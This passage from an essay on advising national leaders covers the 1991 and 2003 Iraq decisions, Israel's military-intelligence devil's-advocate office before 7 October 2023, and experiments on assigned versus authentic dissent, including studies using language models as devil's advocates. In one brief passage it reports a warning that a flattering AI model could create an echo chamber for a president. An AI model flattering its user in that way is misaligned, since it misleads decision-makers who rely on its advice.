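Saunders compares the 1991 Gulf War with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which involved different presidents but many of the same advisers. Dick Cheney was secretary of defense in the first war and vice-president in the second. Colin Powell was the country's top military officer in the first and secretary of state in the second. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, head of the CIA and vice-president. His son had almost no foreign policy experience.

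She argues that a leader's experience changes how experienced advisers behave. A leader who knows the subject can spot what is missing from a briefing, and advisers who expect good questions check their work beforehand. If the leader can't judge the details, advisers know their version will probably go unchallenged. They may grow overconfident and gather information only on the options they have defined. An inexperienced leader also takes a bigger political risk by disagreeing openly with a famous adviser, and so may keep that adviser at a distance. The other advisers have a reason to make their proposals sound more certain than they are.

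In October 1990 the elder Bush asked for a briefing on a plan to attack Iraqi forces. Before he heard it, Cheney and Powell questioned the plan at length at the Pentagon and judged parts of it unwise. The next day Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, also asked many questions and agreed that the military was not ready. In March 2003 the younger Bush asked General Tommy Franks about plans for after the invasion. Franks replied that there would be "lord mayors" in the major cities and towns. The answer seemed to satisfy Bush, and there was little follow-up.

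The 1991 group was the more collegial, and Powell complained that its chumminess made it hard to present his case against using force. The 2003 group was full of rivals. If cohesion were the main danger, the elder Bush's team should have examined the risks less carefully than his son's, but it examined them more carefully.

Saunders concedes that the comparison is imperfect because the attacks of 11 September 2001 came between the wars, Iraq had deteriorated, and inexperience is hard to separate from a preference for force. She adds that by the 2007 troop "surge" the younger Bush was asking more questions, hearing outside experts and overruling powerful opponents. That fits her argument, though four years of a failing war may also explain the change.

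Her account also suggests a limit to what an AI adviser can do for an inexperienced leader. She borrows the political economist Steven Callander's idea that some expertise isn't "invertible", meaning that an expert can't make a novice an expert by passing on one piece of information. A model could have suggested ten good questions about postwar Iraq, but Bush would still have needed to recognise that "lord mayors" was a poor answer to any of them.

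### Who speaks, and how much

Jost, Kertzer and Min (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, studied far more cases, using records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Of these, 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council and the rest were informal. They divided the records into 104,504 uninterrupted statements by 1,134 people.

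To estimate how hawkish each person was, they used Cold War surveys that had asked foreign policy elites about issues such as the Vietnam War and containing communism by force. They fitted a statistical model relating the answers to party, education, military service and other biographical details, then used it to predict a score for everyone in the meetings. This avoids the circular reasoning of calling someone a hawk because they recommended an attack. Coders separately identified 950 decisions about adversaries and classed 702 as conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 as cooperative.

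Jost and colleagues weighted each adviser's hawkishness score by how much that adviser spoke. Moving from the most dovish advisory group to the most hawkish more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions in a meeting. When they used a simple average of everyone who spoke, including the president, the increase was more than sixfold. These figures compare extremes, so replacing one secretary of state would have a much smaller effect. The president's own hawkishness was not systematically related to the decisions, but the sample contains only eight presidents.

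Jost and colleagues provide good evidence that the choice of advisers affects policy under both formal and informal arrangements. Because a president who wants a fight might invite hawks, they controlled for the topic of the meeting, the departments present and whether the meeting was formal, and also compared meetings within the same administration. They found at least five times as much variation in hawkishness within administrations as between them, so presidents were not simply choosing advisers who shared their views. The link between advisers and policy also held when they set the meetings aside and related the hawkishness of the council's senior members each month to American involvement in military disputes. The study was not an experiment, however, and a hawkishness score predicted from biography will be wrong about some individuals.

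Jost and colleagues tested whether hawkish advisers had less effect under more experienced presidents, and found no significant difference. This is evidence against reading Saunders to mean that experience protects leaders from hawkish advice. Both results could be true, because Saunders mainly studies how well a government assesses and reduces the risks of a war, while Jost and colleagues mainly study how conflictual its policies are. An experienced leader may plan a war better and still be as open to hawkish advice as a novice.

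The data stop in 1988, so they cannot show whether presidents give a model's words as much weight as an adviser's. If they do, a model that tends to favour force and answers every question at length would push policy towards force, even though no one appointed it for its views.

### A hub fed by specialised agents

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, proposes something close to a formalistic system in software. He expects presidents to acquire a "Presidential Model" because company executives and the president's own subordinates already use AI. The president would talk to a central hub connected to several AI agents (models set up to carry out particular tasks), each drawing on its own classified and unclassified data. Developers could divide the agents by department, with one each for State, Defense and Treasury, or by function, such as briefings,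 legal analysis and red teaming.

He prefers several agents to one general agent partly for safety. If each agent has a separate index of data, facts that the briefing agent invents about an adversary may never reach the others. Dividing the work should also make it easier for auditors to establish which agent did what. He warns that a model that tends to flatter its user could create a dangerous echo chamber at the top of government.

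DiNapoli does not specify whether the agents would share one underlying model, which matters more here than how many there are. Separate data give the president separate sources of information, and separate instructions make the agents attend to different things. But if developers build all of them on the same model, the same habits of interpretation will shape every answer. Similarly, an analyst sent to read the files in three ministries would find different facts in each but use the same approach to judge an enemy admiral's intentions.

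Keeping the agents' data separate stops one agent's fabrication from spreading to the others, but it doesn't prevent correlated errors. The State agent might read a vague diplomatic note as a bluff, the Defense agent might read ambiguous fleet movements the same way, and a red-team agent running on the same model might miss the mistake too. So the agents can serve as separate advisers on what the files contain, but they are much less independent when interpreting them.

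The hub also carries the usual risk of a formalistic system, though a minister who suspects a bad summary can at least ask for a meeting. DiNapoli assumes that the president would use the model alongside other advice, but he points out that most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president does not have to follow. No existing rule is likely to make a president use different models for different agents.

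### One model at the table, or one for each agency

In a collegial system, the principals might together ask a single model whether the hostile navy is bluffing. They would all hear the same answer and know that it came from one source, and the defence minister could dispute it with an intercept that the foreign minister hadn't seen. But if the model answers before the ministers have given their own views, a friendly group has an easy reason to stop arguing. It would be worse if each minister consulted the same model alone before the meeting, much as Kristersson used his chatbots, because nobody would then know that their agreement had a single source.

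Rival agencies with rival models would be closer to Roosevelt's system. The defence ministry might run one company's model on naval intelligence while the foreign ministry ran another's on embassy cables. Disagreement would be more likely to reach the leader, but so would confusion. Each agency could reword its question until the answer suited it, as the South Korean politicians' exchanges with Gemini suggest. The leader also couldn't tell whether two answers differed because of the documents, the wording or the models.

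Staff could separate some of these causes by asking both models the same question in the same words, several times to allow for chance, then swapping the models' documents and asking again. Suppose the defence ministry's model predicts that the enemy is bluffing and the foreign ministry's model predicts that it will fight. If the predictions switch with the documents, the disagreement comes from the evidence, and the principals should read both files. If each model's prediction stays the same after the swap, the disagreement comes from the models, and the leader should be slower to treat either prediction as a finding about the enemy.

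The test requires someone with access to both agencies' files, and DiNapoli's separate indices would make that access harder to get. The test also takes time. In a fast crisis, a leader may be better off with one model that every principal can see and challenge than with several whose answers nobody has had time to compare.

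## What does Israel's devil's-advocate office show?

Leaders can also make objecting somebody's permanent job. Since 1974 Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, has had an office whose staff argue against its own assessments and can send their objections directly to senior decision-makers. In September 2023 the head of that office reportedly warned, in writing and in person, that Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation. On 7 October Hamas and allied groups attacked Israel and killed around 1,200 people, according to Israeli tallies (Connor, 2025, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*). If the officer's account is right, the warning reached its readers but had no effect.

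### Why Israel created the office

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Aman, Israel's military intelligence agency, had believed that Egypt would not attack without the mobile air defences it needed to occupy most of the Sinai peninsula. According to *7 October* (Bar 2024), Aman ignored information that Egypt had a smaller aim. Egypt wanted to erase the humiliation of its 1967 defeat by holding the banks of the Suez Canal until a ceasefire, which it could do without mobile air defences.

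Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes that a former head of Israel's signals intelligence unit looked for the raw reports that had contradicted the assumption. He found that most had never entered the analysts' files because they had been judged unreliable. A reviewer who read only those files would have thought the evidence fitted the assumption well.

Aman also had a near-monopoly on national assessment, which Israel tried to end after the war. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how the army's regional commands began to produce competing analyses, and how the foreign ministry and the two civilian agencies, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, acquired analysis departments. The government's postwar commission, led by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, also wanted an intelligence adviser to give the prime minister a unified opinion. The agencies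 opposed this, and so did successive prime ministers, who did not want a go-between. Their opposition may have been fortunate, since an adviser who merged the agencies' views could have become a new single source.

The devil's-advocate office was the remedy inside Aman. According to Al Majalla, it came out of the commission's recommendations and was nicknamed Ifha Mistabra, Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true". American agencies attempted a devil's-advocacy programme after the same war, though Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, calls that effort largely unknown.

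### A small office with a direct line

The office criticises the work of Aman's Research Division, which Kuperwasser ran until 2006. He says the office's staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected. They wrote papers countering the division's assessments, and their memos went to Aman's director and all major decision-makers. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. According to Al Majalla, the office can see the same intelligence as the division's analysts.

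Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusion. Kuperwasser says that senior officers did not criticise analysts for writing these memos, but that few were written. He suggests that the official assessment may already have included the analysts' views. Analysts may instead have doubted that dissent would be tolerated, which Kuperwasser, as a former head of the division, was not well placed to find out.

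A 2023 Hebrew book on the office by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to internal documents, gives a less favorable account. Kobi Michael reviewed it in *Intelligence Supervision*, published by Tel Aviv's Institute for National Security Studies. The book describes five decades of ups and downs. Because their job is to unsettle the analysts, the office's staff strain relations with them and may then lose their place in the working discussions where they would learn what the analysts know. As a result, their criticism can miss details. They also often struggle to find a claim to challenge, because analysts state their claims too vaguely or mix several together.

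The paper found that the office was more effective when Aman's director trusted its head. The office therefore depends on the official whose organisation it criticises, much as Destler thought the custodian-manager would depend on the president. Attempts to set up similar bodies in the Mossad and the Shin Bet failed.

By 2023 the office was weak. Bar says that it had lost staff, that its commander held a lower rank than before, and that it no longer mattered. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* puts its staff at "only a handful".

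### Four warnings in September

The main account of what the office did next comes from the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12, as relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The unnamed head of the office sent notes on 21 and 26 September, which he said went to all decision-makers in the army and the political leadership. He made the same case in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly debate before Aman's director the next day.

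He argued that Hamas would soon launch a confrontation, although almost everyone assumed it wanted quiet. He reasoned that Hamas had strategic cause to disrupt two developments. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, showed signs of recovery.

The officer was right about the enemy, the motive and roughly the timing. But in the reported account he gave no date and did not say that thousands of people would cross the border to attack towns and bases. A minister who believed every word might have prepared for another exchange of rockets. The account also rests on a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, eight weeks after the attack, when everyone in Aman had reason to say they had seen it coming. There is some reason to believe him, because the dates and wide distribution of his warnings make his claim easy for an inquiry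 to check.

Other people had much more specific evidence. In early 2022, Israel intercepted a Hamas plan for a mass raid and code-named it "Jericho Wall". *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) describes a report from Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, on a Hamas exercise that rehearsed storming an Israeli outpost and taking 200 to 250 hostages. In the actual attack, Hamas and its allies took 251. A lieutenant colonel had answered warnings from a sergeant in the unit with "It sounds imaginary to me." *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that the sergeant also warned senior intelligence officers by email that the plan was no longer only on paper.

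Bar recounts that on 28 September, the day after the devil's advocate spoke in front of Aman's director, officers finally agreed to discuss a junior analyst's findings on the plan. They set the meeting for after the holidays, but the attack came before then.

Accounts differ on how far up the chain of command these reports went. Junior staff told journalists that senior officers ignored them, while army sources told the broadcaster Kan that the exercise report never reached the highest ranks. Ynetnews' *New revelations on Oct. 7 failures show incorrect assessments* argues that Aman's director, Aharon Haliva, could not have dismissed a warning that nobody in the chain of command had brought him. In either account, the office had a general argument and access to the highest ranks, while the people with the detailed evidence had no such access. The published accounts don't establish whether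 the office and these people ever shared information.

### What the inquiries found

The army's own inquiries, released early in 2025, differ somewhat from the press reports about ignored individuals. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes the inquiry into that night, which found that Aman and the army's Southern Command had received at least five signs of trouble, including the activation of dozens of mobile phone SIM cards in Gaza and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket forces. Officers found a plausible explanation for each, mainly that similar things had happened before without an attack. Investigators blamed a "rigid mindset" and the lack of a structured assessment, and thought that a single authority with the full picture would probably have raised the alert. This complicates the case for several separate advisers, because different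 officers held different pieces of information that night and nobody put them together.

The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, had his own doubts. Israel Hayom (2026) reports that officials told him intelligence was unanimous that Hamas was in routine mode. In his study, he wrote "Do not think this is nothing" at the top of a page and tried to work out what Hamas might be planning. He and the head of Southern Command still decided not to raise the alert.

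Drawing on the same inquiries, Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that Halevi had not known about Jericho Wall. The Shin Bet similarly acknowledged that it had Hamas's battle plans and other warnings but did not take them seriously, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025).

The organisations that had failed ran these investigations themselves. According to Ynetnews, Unit 8200's outgoing commander complained that the army's inquiry had not asked the most crucial questions. In November 2025 a new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several senior officers. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel* reports that he also appointed a retired general, Roni Numa, to examine how the army had handled intelligence on Hamas's attack plans since 2018, a subject its first inquiries had left out.

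Reform since then has emphasised warning and support for troops. Zamir said in September 2025 that Aman was going through a "paradigm shift", with early warning as a priority, according to Israel National News' *IDF Chief of Staff* (2025). By July 2026 Aman had placed forward intelligence centres with units in the field, Ynetnews reports. These centres may greatly help a brigade commander, but they do little for an officer who thinks the national assessment is wrong. Aman officials concede, in Israel National News, that the real test will be the next strategic surprise.

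Some evidence also suggests that the old habits survived. Dozens of Aman reservists complained to the State Comptroller that rigid thinking still stifled dissent, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*. Roll finds in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?* that earlier reviews of Israel's defence institutions led to only partial changes because the institutions resisted and senior politicians lacked the resolve to overrule them.

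### Why did the warnings change nothing?

The office's decline suggests that it had too little authority. A handful of officers under a commander of reduced rank were not comparable to the Research Division, so the office did not meet George's first condition for multiple advocacy. But more authority inside Aman might not have helped much, because Aman itself was struggling to get political leaders to listen. Bar writes that its director used to meet the prime minister at least every three weeks, but met him only once in the government's first year. When Aman revised its annual assessment in March 2023 to warn that war was more likely, its leaders asked to brief the security cabinet, but the political leadership blocked them.

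Perhaps the warnings were too general to act on. Aman and the Shin Bet each issued two documents that year about the growing danger of war, focused mostly on Iran and a coordinated attack on several fronts. Halevi wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu about two and a half months before the attack that deterrence was weakening, according to The Times of Israel's *Weeks before Oct. 7, IDF chief warned Netanyahu*. None of these warnings gave a commander a specific reason to keep more troops near Gaza over a holiday weekend. Harding, though, thinks leaders who now say they needed notice of an imminent planned invasion are setting an impossibly high standard for any intelligence service.

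The shared assumption that Hamas was deterred explains more of the evidence than rank or vagueness does. If rank had been the main problem, the doubts of the army's most senior officer should have been enough. The captured plan, the rehearsals and the SIM cards should have worked better than the devil's advocate's notes if vagueness had been the main problem, but officers read them all as ambition, training or routine. In a later essay in Hebrew, Kuperwasser also blames a deeply rooted misconception about Hamas rather than a lack of information, and he calls for a rethink of how Aman trains its analysts and checks their work. His 2007 paper had presented the devil's-advocate office as a safeguard against this kind of misconception.

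This inference is limited because Halevi had only part of the information that night, and officers held back some warnings to protect secret sources. Most of the detailed reports never reached the people who could have moved a division, so nobody knows how those people would have responded to them.

Another explanation, from Al Majalla, is that readers discounted the office's dissent because they expected it. An office that constantly contradicts a good intelligence service will be wrong most of the time, so people stopped listening. This is one commentator's view, and it doesn't include a count of how often the office was right. But it is plausible, and it is the explanation most relevant to AI.

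### What an objection is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far an objection should move a leader:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(challenge if attack) ÷ P(challenge if no attack)

Odds are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. The prior odds are the leader's odds before hearing the objection, and the posterior odds are the leader's odds afterward. The fraction is how often the office challenges the prevailing view when an attack is coming, divided by how often it does so when none is coming.

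Suppose an attack is coming in 20 of every 1,000 fortnights, so the prior probability is 2 per cent. An office that objects half the time, whatever the enemy is doing, will object in 10 of the 20 fortnights when an attack is coming and 490 of the other 980. Of its 500 objections, 10 precede an attack, or 2 per cent, the same as the prior. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a leader learns nothing from an objection.

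If the office still objects in half the dangerous fortnights but in only a tenth of the quiet ones, it makes 10 objections before attacks and 98 false alarms. The ratio of the two rates is 5, and the probability of an attack after an objection is 10 in 108, or about 9 per cent.

This office is wrong more than nine times out of ten, but a leader would still be foolish to ignore it. When the chance of harm is 2 per cent, a precaution is worth taking only if the harm it would prevent is at least 50 times its cost. At 9 per cent, the harm need be only about 11 times the cost. That might not justify calling up reservists, but it could justify cancelling some holiday leave. An office becomes useless when it objects as often in quiet times as in dangerous ones, but often being wrong, which is Al Majalla's complaint, does not by itself make it useless.

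Repeated warnings add less evidence than they seem to. The four warnings of September 2023 were not independent, because one officer was making the same argument each time. A leader who treated them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would have raised the probability from 2 per cent to about 93. The later warnings deserved extra weight only for showing that the officer was serious and for any new evidence they contained.

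These numbers are illustrative. Estimating the office's real ratio would require counting its challenges in quiet years as well as before attacks. Its mandate makes the problem harder, because the office sometimes wrote worst-case papers as exercises and sometimes argued against an assessment it thought was wrong. An exercise appears on schedule whatever the enemy is doing, so its ratio is close to 1. In his letter the officer described the September thesis as his own central claim, which suggests authentic dissent, meaning dissent from someone who believes the opposing view. A busy minister who received it from the devil's-advocate office could easily have taken it for an exercise. (Psychologists have also tested whether groups respond differently to assigned and sincere dissent.) The office could have reduced the confusion by stating on each memo whether its head believed the argument,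 and how strongly.

The calculation covers only the fact that someone objected. The content of the objection can be valuable even when the ratio is 1, since a reader can check whether the Saudi talks threatened Hamas. That fits the standard proposed by Sternberg and his co-authors, who would judge the office by whether it makes analysts compete over interpretations and expose their assumptions, rather than by whether its forecasts come true. This standard is reasonable for improving research, but it is less useful to a leader who has five minutes and must decide whether to read the memo.

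### A model that objects to everything

Staff can easily instruct an AI model to argue against every assessment. In the blockade case, the model would argue on Monday that the hostile navy will fire on the convoy and on Tuesday, after the analysts had changed their minds, that the navy won't. Because the model always objects, whether or not an attack is coming, the likelihood ratio of an objection is 1 and a 2 per cent risk stays at 2 per cent. Its objections may contain good points, but someone has to read them all to find out.

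A human office has one advantage over a model, which is that readers can learn from its choice of papers to challenge. Six officers can't write a serious memo against every paper that a large research division produces, so the ones they pick show where they think the danger is. A model can quickly produce forty objections, so its readers lose that signal unless the staff deliberately restore it. The staff could let the model answer that it has no serious objection, or limit it to three challenges a month and make it rank the candidates.

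Staff would also have to measure the ratio by giving the model many past assessments, some of which turned out badly, and counting how often it challenges each kind. The events must be ones it could not have read about in training, or it may remember what happened. Wars are too rare for such a test, so staff would have to use smaller events, such as whether rocket fire resumed within a month. A good ratio on those would be encouraging, though it might not hold for a new kind of invasion.

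A model could search raw intelligence for evidence against the current assessment, which the Israeli office was too small to do thoroughly. By 2023 Unit 8200 and other collectors were putting raw intelligence into a shared pool, and analysts took out what they thought they needed. Bar writes that Jericho Wall went into the pool and the right people never took it out. The book on the office had already identified the growing gap between its small staff and the volume of material as a main difficulty. A model's search might have put the rehearsal reports beside the devil's advocate's argument about motive, giving him the detail that his notes lacked.

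Bar would probably be wary of this. He lists reliance on automated processing and neglect of language and culture among the causes of the failure. In 2021 Aman dissolved its unit for open sources, such as news and social media, partly because machine translation had become available. It did so despite warnings that such systems missed religious and cultural allusions. Today's models translate far better, but they can search only the intelligence that has been collected, and by 2023 Israel had largely stopped listening to Hamas's tactical radio traffic.

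## Does assigned dissent work as well as real disagreement?

Groups usually decide better with an assigned dissenter than with none, but a dissenter who really disagrees improves their thinking more. This matters for AI because a model told to object is an assigned dissenter with nothing at stake. Researchers studied both kinds of dissent for decades before anyone assigned a model to dissent.

### Better than agreement

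In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan gave small groups of business students a strategic problem and compared three ways of working on it. In devil's advocacy, half the group proposed a plan and the other half attacked it. In dialectical inquiry, the other half instead built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two halves debated. Consensus groups talked until they agreed. Both kinds of organised conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their groups' decisions more readily.

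Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, suggest that conflict helps groups use abilities they already have. Groups that argued produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, and consensus groups did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers. The groups that argued again made better decisions, so the benefit isn't confined to students.

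Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory research on devil's advocacy found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, add that both techniques had improved on approaches in which an expert advises and nobody objects. A leader who decides after reading one model's memorandum is relying on similarly unchallenged advice.

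It is less clear which technique is better. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions in the 1986 study, but Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, which studied 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The devil's-advocacy groups did take longer to produce a plan. Dialectical inquiry is closer to George's multiple advocacy because the critics have to propose something. In the blockade decision, they would have to say what the government should do instead of sending an escort.

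### Better still if someone means it

Those experiments mostly compared assigned dissent with no dissent. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared assigned dissent with genuine disagreement, using 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. The researchers put some people into three-person groups whose members had all chosen the same option beforehand, and others into groups with a real minority. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers looked at what further information the groups asked for, because people who agree tend to ask for material that supports their choice. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than devil's advocacy.

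If all the ministers think the blockading navy is bluffing, they will probably ask for more signs of a bluff, whereas a minister who thinks it will fight is more likely to ask whether its ships have taken on live ammunition.

Real dissenters can help even when they are wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 three-person groups choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even if no member had initially preferred the best candidate.

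The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared real dissenters with devil's advocates while keeping the arguments the same, so that neither could have more effect simply by arguing better. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the set-up. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read what they thought were other people's arguments, which the experimenters had written in advance. Two of these people shared the participant's preference for a low award. In the dissent conditions, a third, person B, argued for a high one. Some participants learned that this was B's true opinion, others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate mostly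 led them to bolster their original view.

That experiment left the devil's advocate's own opinion unknown, so in a follow-up Nemeth and colleagues compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real position stayed unknown, one who openly disagreed with the assigned position, and one who openly agreed with it. They also counted and rated the solutions people came up with, instead of only coding their thoughts. The authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates. The comparison with the last advocate is the most telling, because listeners knew that this person believed the argument, yet it still stimulated them less when it was assigned.

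In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a person who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking, but you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. An assigned advocate has no opinion to change when you answer an objection well, and when you answer badly, you can tell yourself that the advocate was only doing a job.

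Some of this discounting is reasonable, just as it is with warnings from an office that always objects. But if the devil's advocate says the convoy's harbour is too shallow, the minister can check a chart, whether or not the advocate believes it.

### George Ball and the devil's-advocate label

People in laboratory experiments rarely risk anything by dissenting sincerely. Sincere dissenters in government can lose access, as Hubert Humphrey did in 1965, though George Ball, the under-secretary of state, did not. Ball wrote a 67-page memorandum in October 1964 challenging the assumptions behind escalation in Vietnam, and in July 1965 he told Lyndon Johnson in person that the United States should cut its losses. Johnson questioned him closely and kept inviting him to meetings.

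Johnson also called Ball the devil's advocate. Ball explained in his memoirs that the label gave the administration something to say if outsiders heard that a senior official opposed the war. He was annoyed when academics later took it literally. James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in the same administration, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues had "warmly institutionalized" his doubts. They periodically asked him to speak. In Thomson's view, this let Ball feel that he had fought for the right side and let the others feel that they had given the opposing case a full hearing, while escalation continued.

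Ball sincerely disagreed, but the president described his dissent as assigned, and Ball complained that his role had been misunderstood. Nemeth's results suggest that the label could have weakened his arguments even among people who knew he meant them. Nobody can show that it did, since Johnson had strong political reasons to reject the advice. More generally, routinely hearing objections can make a leader more comfortable ignoring them. A model that adds a paragraph of counterarguments to every memorandum could easily have this effect, and it would not correct readers who misunderstood its role.

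### Team B and critics chosen for their views

Authentic dissent also has a weakness, because someone has to choose the dissenters. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outsiders use classified information to challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet strategic forces. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers had pressed for this. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, examined Soviet objectives under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its report acknowledged that the organisers had picked members known to consider the Soviet threat more serious than the intelligence agencies did.

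The members concluded that Moscow wanted strategic superiority and that American analysts had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought as they did. They had a point, since earlier estimates had underpredicted how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the late 1960s. But they made the opposite mistake of overestimating Soviet capabilities. When they found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working system for detecting submarines without sound, they suggested that it might already have deployed one. They also projected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as the Soviet Union had by then. The Senate intelligence committee later criticised the exercise for drawing the panel from only one part of the range of expert opinion.

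Pipes's panel sincerely disagreed with the estimate, but that did not make the panel a good check. The organisers had replaced one bias with another by choosing members who already thought the estimate too soft. They could have predicted the verdict, so a leader would have learned little from it. The exercise would have been more useful with a second outside panel that thought the estimate too alarming, which is roughly what George's custodian-manager would have arranged.

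Congress required challenges of this general kind in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the misjudgement of Iraq's weapons. Under the Act, the Director of National Intelligence must make a person or office responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also called red-team analysis, "as appropriate". That phrase leaves the agencies a good deal of discretion, and the Act doesn't specify who should write the alternative or whether its author should believe it. An agency could plausibly meet the requirement by convening a new Team B, setting up an office like Israel's, or having a model write objections.

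### A model as the devil's advocate

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the last option in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They recruited 350 people online, in 120 groups of two or three, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from an AI program called RiskComp, which the researchers had trained on biased data so that it would do badly on Black defendants with few earlier offences. In most groups, a devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, joined the discussion. It argued either against RiskComp or against the group's majority, and it either raised points only at the start or kept replying.

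Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that kept replying and argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 on a standardised scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.269, barely excluding zero. With four versions tested, one such result could be luck. No version significantly reduced reliance on RiskComp when it was wrong. Accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendant RiskComp had trained on. A government would most want help with unfamiliar cases, because its other models are most likely to fail in a new crisis.

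Chiang and colleagues suggest that arguing against the majority achieved little partly because a devil's advocate is less persuasive than an authentic dissenter. This can't be the whole explanation, since the version that argued against RiskComp was no more authentic but worked better. People may find it easier to abandon a program's prediction than their own. As in 1986, satisfaction was a poor guide to the quality of the decision. Members of the groups that did best gave the lowest ratings of their own performance and thought their teammates' information less useful than members of groups without a devil's advocate did.

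Devil's advocate may not be the best role for a model. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared AI as recommender, analyst and devil's advocate, and found strengths and limits in each. It suggests that when a model performs poorly, having it analyse the options may be better than having it recommend one.

The strongest evidence that a model can make groups more accurate comes from a study in which dissent was only one of the ways the model could intervene. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 three-person groups a hiring task in which each member held some facts about the candidates that the others lacked. In two-thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 monitored the chat. After each new message, it scored how much a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's-advocate message would help, and it intervened only if the best score was above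 70 out of 100. It had no access to the candidates' ratings or the correct choice.

All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 per cent of groups without the model (15 of 46) and in 56.5 per cent of groups with it, both when the model wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. The devil's advocate may not have caused this large improvement, because nearly everyone also received a summary and Córdova and colleagues did not test the interventions separately. A group also had to be unanimous to count as correct, and groups with the model were much more likely to reach unanimity. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping people agree on what they had already worked out.

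Another advantage was that the group members' information initially pointed to different candidates, so the model was helping people who already had reason to disagree. The result does not show that the model could help three people who all favoured the same wrong candidate. Schulz-Hardt's groups had hardly ever succeeded in that situation, and it is the one in which a government would most need a substitute for a missing dissenter.

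### Does the junior person speak up?

A model could also help by making it safer for a person to disagree. Nemeth points out in Behavioral Scientist that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so a single challenger can free others to speak even if the challenger is wrong. If a model's objection has the same effect, it could free a desk officer to disagree without having to go first, even if it doesn't convince the minister.

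Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups (*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, 2026). Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the juniors believed the seniors would decide whether to give them a bonus. The instructions steered seniors towards safe choices and juniors towards bold ones. Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send private objections to GPT-4o, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

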